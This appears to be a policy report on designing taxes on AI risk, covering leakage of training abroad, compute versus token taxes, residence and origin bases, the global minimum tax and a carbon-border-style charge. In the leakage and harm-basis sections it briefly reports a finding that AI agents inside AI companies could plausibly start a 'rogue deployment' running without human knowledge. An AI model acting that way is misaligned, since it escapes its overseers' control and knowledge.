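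Published promises are weaker evidence than tests. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers from several countries promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls compliance patchy worldwide and reports that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their promises when the article appeared. Z.ai has since helped write a risk framework for open-weight models (models that anyone can download), but the framework offers guidance to developers in general and doesn't bind Z.ai.

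Risk depends on capability as well as care. CAISI estimates that the best American models are roughly eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A careless developer with a weaker model may create less risk per dollar than a careful developer at the frontier. But many Chinese developers release their weights, which lets users remove the safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a serious misuse risk but finds no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes loss of control more likely. The ratio could therefore be well above 1 for misuse and close to 1 for loss of control.

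Home's developers may not be more careful than those abroad. Leading American developers had serious safety incidents in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got access that year to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR didn't study Chinese developers in the same way, so the finding doesn't show which country's developers are safer, but it makes it harder to assume that r_home is low.

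A ratio between 1 and 3 for foreign rivals seems plausible, but that is a judgement based on grades and tests of safeguards. If L is 0.3, it implies risk leakage of 30 to 90 percent. In the short run, chip supply is nearly fixed and L might be close to 1, so a ratio in the upper part of the range would make the tax backfire.

### When the tax changes how careful developers are

So far r_home has stayed fixed, but the tax could also change how safely Home's developers do their remaining work. Let X be the activity in Home before the tax, and let δ be the fall in expected harm per unit of the work that remains. World risk then changes by

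−A (r_home − L r_abroad) − δ (X − A)

Suppose Home starts with 10 billion dollars of training and the tax cuts it by 1 billion. In the worst row of the table, the tax raised expected harm by 40 million dollars. The remaining 9 billion dollars of training carries 1.8 billion dollars of expected harm, so a 2.2 percent fall in its risk per dollar would cancel the increase. With a ratio of 2, the tax lowered expected harm by 80 million dollars, and a 4.4 percent rise in risk per dollar on the remaining training would cancel that reduction.

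Unlike a tax on assessed risk, a compute tax doesn't directly reward care, and it makes compute-heavy safety tests more expensive unless it exempts safety work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects safety. Developers race for a prize, and each divides the compute it buys between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer also suffers a loss.

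Leaving out constants, the model has two equations:

performance = P^β

safety = S^α ÷ performance^θ

P and S are the compute that a developer uses for performance and for safety. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety, respectively, improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. "Safety" here means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster.

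When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. Developers respond to the higher price by buying less compute for both safety and performance. Less safety compute makes their systems more dangerous, but weaker systems are easier to make safe. The risk falls when the second effect is larger.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster halves both kinds of spending. The chance falls to about 7 percent if θ is 2, but rises to about 12 percent if θ is 0.5.

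Nobody knows the value of θ. Asia Society heard from several people in China that American compute restrictions leave developers there with fewer resources for testing, which is consistent with a low θ. But Chinese developers want those restrictions lifted, so they have a reason to say this. A high θ seems more plausible for catastrophic risks, because a system that can plan a cyberattack needs safeguards that a weak chatbot doesn't.

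A one-country tax also changes developers' relative positions. Jensen and colleagues examine subsidies to one developer, and a tax on Home's developers is partly like a subsidy to their rivals. When θ is high, subsidizing the more productive developer is usually better for safety than giving the same subsidy to a weaker one, because a developer with a comfortable lead can afford to spend more on safety. If Home has the leading developers, taxing them narrows their lead and could make safety worse. So when θ is high, the tax helps safety by making compute more expensive but could hurt it by narrowing the lead, and the model doesn't show which effect is larger.

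The model supports the worry about careless rivals only under some conditions. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising a careful developer is better than subsidising one that thinks safety is very easy, provided the difference between them is large enough. When the difference is small, subsidising the careful developer can be worse, because its competitor then cuts corners to keep up.

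Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically at selected values but did not prove them. The developers in their model can't enter the race, leave it or move abroad, so the model provides no information about L.

Taxing only part of the supply chain could also lead companies to take less care over safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. In the model, a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement would. The model covers minimum standards rather than taxes, but a mild tax on specialists alone might carry a similar risk.

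### Would rivals who catch up be less careful?

Opponents of unilateral rules often argue that such rules help a less careful country win the AI race. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with "formidable capabilities" and calls their systems a growing threat to American security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race can leave less time and money for safety. It warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable.

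Even without a tax, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some of them cited competitors, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. A tax that let rivals catch up might add to the pressure to weaken such promises.

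Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. Players in pairs repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

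The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players took about as many risks with a 60 percent maximum as with 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In further analysis, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had chosen it. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but that result is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the fullest analysis.

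If the pattern holds for companies, it only partly supports the race argument. A foreign rival that catches up would become more careful, while Home's developers would become less careful after losing their lead. The danger would then come partly from a rise in r_home. The experiment is very different from real AI development, though. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.

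One reply is that slowing the leader may slow everyone, because followers learn from it which methods work, copy its products and sometimes train on its model's answers. The tax could then reduce dangerous activity abroad, much as cleaner technology can spread from a country with a carbon price.

The eight-month American lead doesn't show whether this is true. Suppose both countries progress at the same speed and a tax slows the American frontier by a quarter. If Chinese developers mostly copy, they slow down too and stay eight months behind. If they don't depend on American advances at all, they catch up after 32 months. Chinese developers probably fall between these two cases, and followers should depend less on the leader as they get closer.

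Another reply is that companies and politicians use the fear of losing the race to block rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which each country drops safeguards to get ahead and all end up less safe. He points to a proposed ten-year ban on American state AI laws, whose supporters warned of losing to China, and to OpenAI's suggestion in 2023 that it might leave the European Union over its rules.

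Abiri argues that a country gains little by giving up safety, because leads don't last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. This is a good objection to dropping all rules for a temporary lead, but it doesn't show that leakage would be small. If rivals can catch up that quickly, they can also replace Home's developers quickly. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, but this is less reassuring for a tax, which is meant to make some projects too expensive.

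A company's threat to leave is weak evidence that it would, because the company gains if lawmakers believe the threat. A government could ask where the company would find chips and power abroad, and how long the move would delay its next model.

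## Should the tax fall where AI is made or where it is used?

A tax on using AI is harder to avoid than a tax on making it, because a developer can move training abroad but can escape a tax on use only by giving up customers. However, Home has only a fifth of the developer's customers, and some of the worst dangers arise before a model has any customers. A country that hosts much of the world's training will probably reduce risk more by taxing where AI is made, while a country that mostly imports AI has little choice but to tax where people use it.

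### Two ways to tax one training run

On an origin basis, a country taxes the computation that takes place on its territory. On a destination basis, it taxes AI in proportion to sales to customers on its territory. Let K be the cost of a training run, t the tax rate and s the share of the model's sales in Home. Then

origin tax = t × K if the run takes place in Home, and 0 if it doesn't

destination tax = t × s × K, wherever the run takes place

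In the running example, K is 1 billion dollars, t is 20 percent and s is one fifth.

| Who pays | Origin tax | Destination tax |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, training in Home | $200 million | $40 million |
| The developer, training abroad | 0 | $40 million |
| A foreign rival with the same costs and sales | 0 | $40 million |

Moving abroad saves 200 million dollars under the origin tax and nothing under the destination tax. The destination tax also removes the rival's cost advantage, because both companies pay it on sales in Home and neither pays it on sales elsewhere. Leakage through chip prices can still occur.

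Home could turn an origin tax into a destination tax by adding a matching charge on imported AI and refunding the tax on exports. If Home added the charge without the refund, the developer would owe 200 million dollars if it trained in Home but 40 million if it trained abroad, so moving would still save it 160 million.

### What the destination tax gives up

The 200 million dollars in the example is the expected harm to the whole world, and the destination tax covers only 40 million of it. An extra dollar of training costs the developer 4 cents in tax instead of 20. If people in Home would suffer a fifth of the harm, 40 million dollars is the right charge for the harm to them. A government that cared only about its own residents might stop there, but the tax would then not cover the harm to everyone else.

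Home could multiply the rate by five, to 100 percent. The destination tax would then collect 200 million dollars again, but the developer would have more reason to stop selling in Home. In the earlier break-even example, the model earned 2.4 billion dollars after running costs, and a fifth of that, 480 million, came from Home. Leaving would save the developer 200 million dollars in tax but lose it 480 million in earnings, so it would stay.

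If the chance of disaster were one in 5,000, the expected harm would be 2 billion dollars, and Home would have to collect that whole amount from a market worth 480 million to the developer. The developer would withdraw from Home and pay no tax. Its other customers would still bring in 1.92 billion dollars, enough to pay for the training run, so the run would go ahead and people in Home would face the same danger without having the model.

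The origin tax cuts world training more than the destination tax only if enough training stays in Home. Suppose every developer makes a fifth of its sales in Home. The destination tax then adds 4 percent to the cost of all the world's training, while the origin tax adds 20 percent to the cost of whatever training stays in Home. If developers cut back in proportion to the added cost, the two taxes have the same effect when a fifth of world training stays in Home. A country that began with 60 percent of world training could therefore lose two thirds of it before the destination tax became the better choice, but for a country that began with 5 percent, the destination tax is better from the start. This comparison leaves out foreign rivals' gains under the origin tax, and including them would favour the destination tax somewhat more.

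### Matching the base to the harm

Faivre and Cen, who would tax harm from production close to its source, suggest taxing close to the customer when harm grows with use, demand responds to price and customers have less harmful alternatives. Applied to AI risk, their rule gives roughly this division:

| Where the harm arises | Example | Better basis | What Home's tax misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Developers lose control of a model before releasing it | Origin | Training abroad |
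| Internal use | AI agents do damage while working on the developer's own research | Origin, on inference as well as training | The same work in foreign data centres |
| Use that harms the customer | A chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves | Destination | Very little |
| Use that harms other people | A customer plans a cyberattack with a model's help | Destination | Attackers who buy access in other countries |

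Tax proposals usually give too little attention to AI companies' internal use of their own systems. METR found that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and the systems involved may have no outside customers. If a system has no outside customers, a destination tax on it is zero, however dangerous it is.

The destination basis works best when the customer and the victim are in the same place. A customer anywhere can launch a cyberattack or release an engineered virus, so a destination-based tax would discourage only the fifth of use that happens in Home. The origin basis could cover more of that risk if Home hosted the data centres that served foreign customers, but providers can move inference abroad too.

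Some risks depend on how customers run a model. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a post by the blogger thezvi from the time of GPT-4, discusses Brian Slesinsky's proposal for a small tax on each request that a program sends to a language model. Slesinsky considered a chatbot fairly safe because it does nothing while its user decides what to type next. He wanted to discourage people from leaving models to run in a loop without supervision. A tax aimed at that danger would naturally fall on use.

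A government could also combine the two bases. Suppose 150 million dollars of the expected harm comes from training and internal use, and 50 million from customers' use. Home could tax training at 15 percent on an origin basis and collect a fifth of the 50 million, or 10 million dollars, on a destination basis. Leaving would then save the developer 150 million dollars instead of 200 million. If going abroad costs an extra 100 million dollars plus 100 million for each month of delay, as before, the developer would leave only if the delay were less than half a month, rather than less than a month. Splitting the tax reduces the incentive to move, but it also taxes less of the harm from use.

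### The token tax

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a destination tax on tokens. The provider would pay a percentage of what it bills for tokens to the country where it bills the user. Greece or Argentina could therefore collect the tax without hosting a developer or a data centre, and a provider couldn't reduce the tax by running the model in a low-tax country.

Providers could cheat by reporting too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the reported number against its own records. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. They acknowledge that only these inspections would work today, because researchers haven't solved the technical problems with the two easier methods.

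The tax was designed for economic risks, such as lost government revenue and falling wages, and it would need changes to work as a tax on AI risk. It applies only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another is exempt. The exemption makes sense for raising revenue, but a company's AI agents can do as much damage as a consumer's, so a tax on AI risk would have to cover business use as well.

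The rate would also have to depend on how dangerous a model is. Irwin and colleagues already want different rates for different model families, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A government could use the same system to charge more for models that did badly in safety tests.

Tokens have one advantage over computation as a measure of use if the harm depends on what the model writes. When a developer halves the computation needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a tax on computation also falls by half, but a token tax stays the same. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes.

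Faivre and Cen's tax would miss tokens that companies generate themselves rather than buy. They warn that taxing purchased AI could encourage companies to develop their own, although they think a low rate might not, because building a model is expensive. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers also has no token bill to tax.

### If the computers move abroad

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) illustrates why a destination tax is hard to avoid. It simulates a country like Britain that imports its AI. A foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee worth about 13 percent of the country's output. The country can put a 10 percent levy on the AI revenue earned there, or it can take 30 percent of the licence fee before the money leaves (a withholding tax).

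Wossnig then lowers the share of AI computing done inside the country from 100 percent to 20 percent. The levy still raises about 3.7 percent of output and the withholding tax about 3.9 percent, because neither depends on where the servers are. As Wossnig acknowledges, this result follows from how the model defines the tax base, so it isn't evidence about how companies would behave.

Companies can also avoid tax by changing where they record a transaction. In a further experiment, the owner can record part of the licence fee in a low-tax country. As this becomes easier, the country's revenue under a full set of taxes falls from about 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output, a loss of 30 percent. A destination tax on AI risk would have a similar weakness if a multinational company in Home could buy its AI through an office abroad. To prevent this, the tax would have to depend on who uses the service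 as well as who receives the bill.

The simulation measures revenue, not risk. Moving the licence fee on paper cuts revenue without moving any AI activity, so the 30 percent revenue loss isn't a leakage rate. Revenue could also hold steady while every dangerous training run took place abroad. The model doesn't treat training as a separate activity, and AI spreads through its simulated economy on a fixed schedule. The size of the licence fee is an assumption about a mature industry, and Wossnig notes that the 30 percent withholding rate is higher than tax treaties usually allow.

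### Would a tax on use reduce training?

The main objection to taxing use is that it leaves training untaxed. thezvi argues that the greatest danger lies in training very large models, and that each request to a finished model adds little risk and costs little to answer. A tax on requests would then mostly discourage small, useful tasks. It could also favour the most powerful models, because a developer that pays a fixed tax per request wants each request to be worth more. thezvi would rather tax training runs, at a rate that rises with their size.

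The point about powerful models applies to a fixed charge per request, but a tax set as a percentage of the bill, like the token tax, doesn't create the same incentive. The broader objection is harder to answer.

One reply is that a tax on sales makes training less attractive, because developers train models in the expectation of selling them later. Developers do seem to invest with later sales in mind. Wossnig cites reports that OpenAI was spending well over a dollar for every dollar of revenue and didn't expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030. A permanent tax on future sales would reduce the return on models that developers are training now.

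But the effect of one country's tax would be small. Suppose Home takes a share v of what the model earns from customers there, after running costs. The developer keeps a fraction 1 − vs of its worldwide earnings, where s is still Home's share of sales. This discourages extra training as much as a tax on computation at the rate

vs ÷ (1 − vs)

If v is 10 percent and s is one fifth, the equivalent tax on computation is about 2 percent. To match the 20 percent tax on training, Home would have to take 83 percent of what the model earns in Home. If every country took 10 percent, the equivalent rate would be about 11 percent, so the reply is much stronger when many countries share the tax.

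This calculation concerns a tax on earnings. Under the destination tax in the earlier table, the bill instead rises with the cost of training. That tax is equivalent to a 4 percent tax on computation and gives the developer a direct reason to train less. A government that wants to reduce training by taxing AI where it is used should therefore base the charge on the computation behind each model, even though tokens or revenue would be easier to measure.

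Supporters of the token tax don't want it to reduce training much, and Irwin and colleagues count it as an advantage that taxing final use does little to discourage investment in AI. If they are right, the token tax is a poor way to reduce the risk from training. But the tax may discourage investment more than they think, because unlike a general tax on consumption, a tax on AI alone makes AI less profitable than other products. In Wossnig's simulation, the owner supplies less AI as the tax rises, and the country's output falls to about four fifths of its untaxed level. Wossnig took the strength of this response from studies of ordinary business investment, because no country has taxed AI in this way for long enough to measure it.

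The reply also fails when a developer trains a model for its own use. Home could partly fix this by taxing a company's total training costs, including those of internal models, in proportion to the company's sales in Home. A company that trained abroad and sold nothing in Home would still owe nothing on either basis, even if its owners, managers and researchers all lived in Home.

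## Can a country tax its own developers wherever they train?

Home can tax its own developers wherever they train, and a large, established company would probably find the tax hard to escape. But foreign rivals wouldn't pay it, and anyone planning a new AI company would have a reason to found it somewhere else.

A tax on a residence basis applies to a company wherever it trains. The developer in Home owes 200 million dollars on its billion-dollar training run whether the computers are in Home or in Norway. The opposite is a territorial tax, which is the same as a tax on an origin basis. Home could also combine the two and tax each run only once.

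| Company's residence | Where it trains | Territorial tax | Residence tax | Combined tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Home | Abroad | 0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Abroad | Home | $200 million | 0 | $200 million |
| Abroad | Abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a pure residence tax, a foreign company could train in Home's data centres and owe nothing, so a Home developer could escape the tax by changing its legal residence without moving any chips. No activity would leak abroad, but the tax would no longer reduce activity at Home. To escape the combined tax, the developer would have to move both its legal residence and its training.

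A foreign rival that trains abroad owes nothing in any version, so activity can still leak through lost customers and cheaper chips.

### Taxing what subsidiaries do abroad

A developer could avoid a simple residence tax by setting up a subsidiary in Norway, because the subsidiary is legally a separate Norwegian company. Income tax systems address this with rules on controlled foreign companies, which treat some or all of a subsidiary's income as if the parent had earned it. A tax on training could copy these rules by adding the subsidiary's computation to the parent's.

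These rules work only when residents own enough of the foreign company. Bloomberg Tax's *'Side by Side' Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two's Staying Power* notes that the exposure of American partnerships and similar firms with many owners often depends on whether any owner holds at least 10 percent. A foreign AI company with many small investors from Home might escape the rules in the same way.

Computation is harder to shift on paper than profit. A multinational can move profit by having one subsidiary charge another for using a patent. *How Does the One Big Beautiful Bill Act Change US International Taxation?* (Brosy, 2026) cites a study that found American companies still reported nearly half of their foreign income in tax havens in 2020. A training run uses real chips and electricity, so a developer would have to avoid the tax another way, such as by paying an independent foreign company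 to train the model and then buying the weights. Home would have to tax commissioned training too, much as the American remote-access rule covers it.

The United States taxes its companies' foreign profits, but more lightly than their profits at home. Until 2017 it mostly taxed foreign profits only when a company brought them home. Since January 2026 the minimum rate on foreign subsidiaries' income has been 12.6 percent, compared with the ordinary 21 percent, and companies get a credit for 90 percent of the foreign tax paid.

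Even a discounted rate on runs abroad could keep a training run in Home. At three fifths of the full rate, the developer would owe 120 million dollars on a run abroad and save only 80 million in tax by moving. In the earlier break-even example, training abroad cost at least 100 million dollars extra, so the developer would stay.

Until the end of 2025, American tax rules let companies exclude foreign income equal to 10 percent of their tangible assets abroad. A company with a billion-dollar data centre abroad could therefore exclude 100 million dollars of income a year, saving up to 10.5 million in tax at the rate of the time. Brosy finds that this effectively subsidised offshore investment. Congress has repealed the exclusion.

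The new rules still pool income from all of a company's subsidiaries, so high taxes in one country can offset the tax due on income from another. A tax on AI risk should avoid this. Suppose a developer splits its billion dollars equally between a country that taxes training at 40 percent and one that doesn't. With full pooling, the 200 million dollars it pays to the high-tax country cancels its whole bill in Home. Without pooling, it still owes Home 100 million dollars for the untaxed half.

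### The global minimum tax

Working through the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, 147 countries and jurisdictions have designed a minimum tax on multinationals' profits. It sets a 15 percent floor in each country for multinationals with more than 750 million euros in revenue in at least two of the previous four years, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Impact of the G7's Pillar 2 Statement on US-Parented Multinational Groups*.

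If a subsidiary earns 100 million dollars in a country with no profit tax, that country can collect the 15 million itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, as Tax Foundation explains. If neither collects the full amount, other countries where the group operates can collect the rest.

The same order would suit a tax on AI risk. The host country would have the first claim on the revenue, which would give it a reason to adopt the tax. The backstop would apply to a developer whose parent had moved to a country without the tax, as long as the group still operated in a participating country.

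But profit is as poor a measure of danger as revenue, so the tax base would have to change. Home would also have to stop host countries from handing the tax back as subsidies. The global minimum tax now allows some of this. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (2026) explains that certain tax incentives no longer trigger extra tax, usually up to a cap of 5.5 percent of a company's payroll costs or tangible-asset depreciation in the country, whichever is higher.

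Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* argues that if one country alone taxed its largest companies more heavily, they would probably move profits abroad. It proposes raising the global minimum tax rate instead, perhaps to 25 percent, which would reduce the reward for shifting profits.

The politics are also discouraging. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* describes a January 2026 deal among the 147 members that exempts American groups from much of the global minimum tax. For fiscal years from 2026, neither the parent-country rule nor the backstop applies to a group whose ultimate parent is in the United States, though host countries can still collect the minimum themselves. Other countries can apply for the same treatment if their own taxes are strict enough, but Wolters Kluwer reports that only the United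 States has it so far. The members plan to review the effects by 2029.

The exemption can save companies money even though the United States has its own minimum tax. Bloomberg Tax gives the example of a subsidiary in a country with a tax holiday. The subsidiary's income would often be taxed at about 12.6 percent under American rules and 15 percent under the global ones, a difference of about 2.4 million dollars on 100 million dollars of profit.

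Within weeks, a growing number of foreign multinationals were exploring a move of their parent companies to the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Global Tax Deal Boosts US Allure for Companies Weighing a Move* (2026). Better access to capital also attracted them, and companies that explore a move may not make one. Still, a tax that depends on where the parent company is based will lead companies to consider moving it.

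### When companies leave on paper

The United States used to have the opposite problem, with American companies trying to move their legal home abroad through corporate inversions. In an inversion, a company puts a new foreign parent on top of itself, often by merging with a smaller foreign firm, while its managers and factories stay where they are. *The impact of Pillar 2 rules and the side-by-side framework*, from the Dutch accounting firm aaff, dates those attempts to the years before 2017 and describes a reversal since then.

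Congress restricted inversions in 2004. If the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent, American law generally treats that parent as an American company. Companies then looked for foreign partners large enough to keep them below the limit. The Treasury tightened the rules several times between 2014 and 2016, and Pfizer dropped a $160 billion merger with Ireland-based Allergan days after the last of these changes. In 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, which removed much of the reason to leave. It is hard to say how much of the decline in inversions came from the restrictions and how much from the lower rate.

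A similar rule would fit a tax on AI risk well, because it doesn't depend on profit. Home could keep treating a developer as resident if it had the same owners after the move, or if the same people ran it from the same offices. This wouldn't catch a company founded abroad, and it would do little about a real foreign takeover. If the tax costs the developer 200 million dollars a year indefinitely, escaping it is worth about 2 billion dollars today at a 10 percent discount rate. A foreign buyer whose ownership ended the tax could outbid a buyer from Home by up to that amount.

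Many countries also levy exit taxes, which treat a departing company as if it had sold its assets and tax the gain. EU law requires member states to have one. Suppose Home's developer is worth 100 billion dollars, nearly all of it unrealised gain, and Home taxes the gain at 20 percent. If the developer left, it would escape a risk tax worth 2 billion dollars but bring forward a tax bill of almost 20 billion. Leaving costs less than the full bill, because the developer would have owed some of that tax later anyway, but probably still enough to keep it in Home.

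An exit tax has little to do with risk, because the developer has already paid the risk tax on the models it trained, and the harm from its future models hasn't happened yet. The exit tax works only as a deterrent, and a start-up with no gains would owe almost nothing. The deterrent might also fail if the risk tax were much higher. If each training run had a one in 5,000 chance of disaster, the risk tax would be 2 billion dollars per run, and the developer would have to give up runs that earn 1.4 billion dollars each before tax. If it would otherwise do one such run a year, leaving would be worth about 14 billion dollars.

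### How mobile is a frontier developer?

A frontier developer that moved its legal address out of the United States could lose many of the benefits of being based there, and that loss would matter more than the expense of the move.

Investors are probably the strongest tie keeping AI developers in the United States. American AI start-ups raised nearly 270 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, more than 13 times as much as Chinese ones, according to a KPMG report cited in AsiaOne's *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall*. American investors can also fund foreign companies, which weakens the tie, but the US government restricts their investment in Chinese AI.

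American law generally bars federal agencies from buying from inverted companies, and a developer with classified work would find it very hard to come under foreign control. A company can copy its weights abroad in hours, but transferring ownership of them could trigger tax on the gain, and a government could require a licence on security grounds.

A developer's researchers can stay in California while its parent company moves to Dublin, so having staff in a country ties a company to it less than it seems to. How Home defines residence therefore matters. The United States defines it mainly by where a company is incorporated, which founders can easily choose. Britain also considers where directors actually run the company, so a company would have to move at least its senior management to leave.

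This suggests that few of the largest American developers would leave over a 20 percent tax on training. A developer in a smaller country can leave much more easily if most of its investors, customers and computers are already abroad, and new companies can choose their country most easily of all. A residence tax might therefore cause almost no departures from Home for years while founders started their companies in other countries, and a count of departures would miss those companies.

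### Manus leaves China

Manus, a start-up that launched an AI agent in China in early 2025, shows how quickly a company can change countries. In May it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. In July it closed its Chinese offices, laid off dozens of staff and then moved to Singapore. Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that Manus didn't ask Chinese regulators for approval. Its parent company also re-incorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on moving technology and capital abroad. In December Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion.

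Beijing responded after the company had left. It opened an investigation in January 2026, summoned the two founders in March and then barred them from leaving China, according to Reuters' sources. On 27 April it ordered the parties to undo the sale. Carl Li, a lawyer at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, said that regulators no longer look only at where a company is incorporated, and may also consider where its technology originated and where it does its core research.

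In June, Manus's early investors were planning to buy it back from Meta, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that Manus became independent again on 1 September and began hiring a team to make products for China. But it kept its base in Singapore, where the founders appeared at a product launch that month. It then raised more than 500 million dollars, and earlier press reports had valued it at 4 billion, twice what Meta offered (Boursorama, *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, 2026).

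So China stopped the sale but hasn't brought the company home. China's power came largely from having the founders within reach, and few democracies would hold people in the country to protect a tax. Manus left for capital and freedom from regulation, and no tax motive appears in these accounts. It was unusually easy to move because it builds no model of its own and runs its agent on Western ones. A frontier developer would be harder to move because it would have far more staff, contracts and computers.

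### Trump's "tremendous tax"

The nearest thing to a residence-based AI tax in current politics is a threat by President Trump. At a press conference on 20 November 2026, he said that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, but he didn't explain how.

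It isn't clear whether Trump meant a tax or a ban. Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas* quotes him saying first that companies wouldn't be allowed to build abroad, then that they could but would pay for it. A White House summary, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), says only that the administration won't allow it. Trump said he hadn't yet told his officials. Two days later there was still no rate or timetable, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

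Trump probably can't impose such a tax alone. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and he named no law that delegates it to him. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) points out that tariffs generally apply to imported goods, and a data centre in Finland isn't an import just because an American company owns it. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the president's main emergency economic law doesn't authorise tariffs. Congress could pass the tax, but Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and may not want to.

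Even with a legal basis, the charge would do little about AI risk. It would penalise building data centres abroad while leaving the same training untaxed at home. It would also apply to data centres that only process requests from nearby customers. If it applied only to companies that build data centres, an American developer could avoid it by renting computers from a Finnish owner. To work as a tax on AI risk, it would have to apply to the computation a company uses, at home and abroad, whoever owns the data centre.

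## How would a border charge on foreign AI services be calculated and collected?

Home could collect a border charge on foreign AI much as countries already collect value-added tax (VAT) on foreign software and streaming. Working out the amount would be harder. The EU can charge for the carbon emitted in making each tonne of imported steel, but training a model is a one-off cost, and no particular part of it is attributable to customers in Home.

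### How the EU charges for carbon

*Regulation (EU) 2023/956 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out the rules for CBAM, the EU's carbon border charge. Take a German company that imports 1,000 tonnes of steel a year.

Before importing covered goods, the company has to become an authorised declarant by showing that it can afford the charge and has no unpaid taxes. Customs officers turn away these goods from anyone else. Companies that import no more than 50 tonnes a year are exempt. The European Commission reviews that limit every year, aiming to exempt no more than 1 percent of the emissions in imports.

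The foreign steelmaker then calculates its emissions per tonne at the plant that made the steel. An accredited verifier checks the figure, normally visiting the plant in the first year and at least once every two years after that, according to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). An importer without a verified figure must use a default value for that product and country. The EU adds a mark-up to the default values to encourage importers to use real data, according to *CBAM certificates and price* on Luxembourg's environment portal.

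Default values and real data can produce very different charges. Smith (2026), in *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, puts the charge on one type of Indian steel at 254.13 euros a tonne with the default value. Real data might cut the charge to about a fifth of that, but this estimate comes from a carbon-data company that has an interest in selling such data.

The importer pays by buying certificates, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Their price follows the price of permits in the EU's carbon market. It was 82.32 euros in the third quarter of 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026). If making each tonne of the German company's steel emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the company would need 2,000 certificates, costing about 165,000 euros. The company can subtract any carbon price the steelmaker paid abroad.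 For now it also gets a large reduction, because European steelmakers still receive free permits.

The company has until 30 September 2027 to declare its 2026 imports and hand over the certificates. If it has too few, it pays the same penalty for each missing certificate as a European factory pays for each missing permit, and still owes the certificates. An importer that never got authorised generally pays three to five times that penalty. The EU won't start selling certificates until February 2027, so these last steps are untested.

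### The same steps for AI

| Step in the EU | Closest equivalent for AI | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Customs officers stop unauthorised imports | Home registers foreign AI sellers | AI services don't pass through customs |
| Small importers are exempt | Models trained with little computation are exempt | Better training methods make small models more capable |
| The steelmaker measures emissions per tonne | The developer reports the computation behind its model | Training has no natural amount per sale |
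| A verifier visits the plant | A verifier checks records of the training run | The run is over before the model goes on sale |
| Default values depend on product and country | Home estimates the computation behind each model | Outsiders may guess badly |
| The price follows the EU's carbon market | Home uses its own tax rate | AI risk has no market price |

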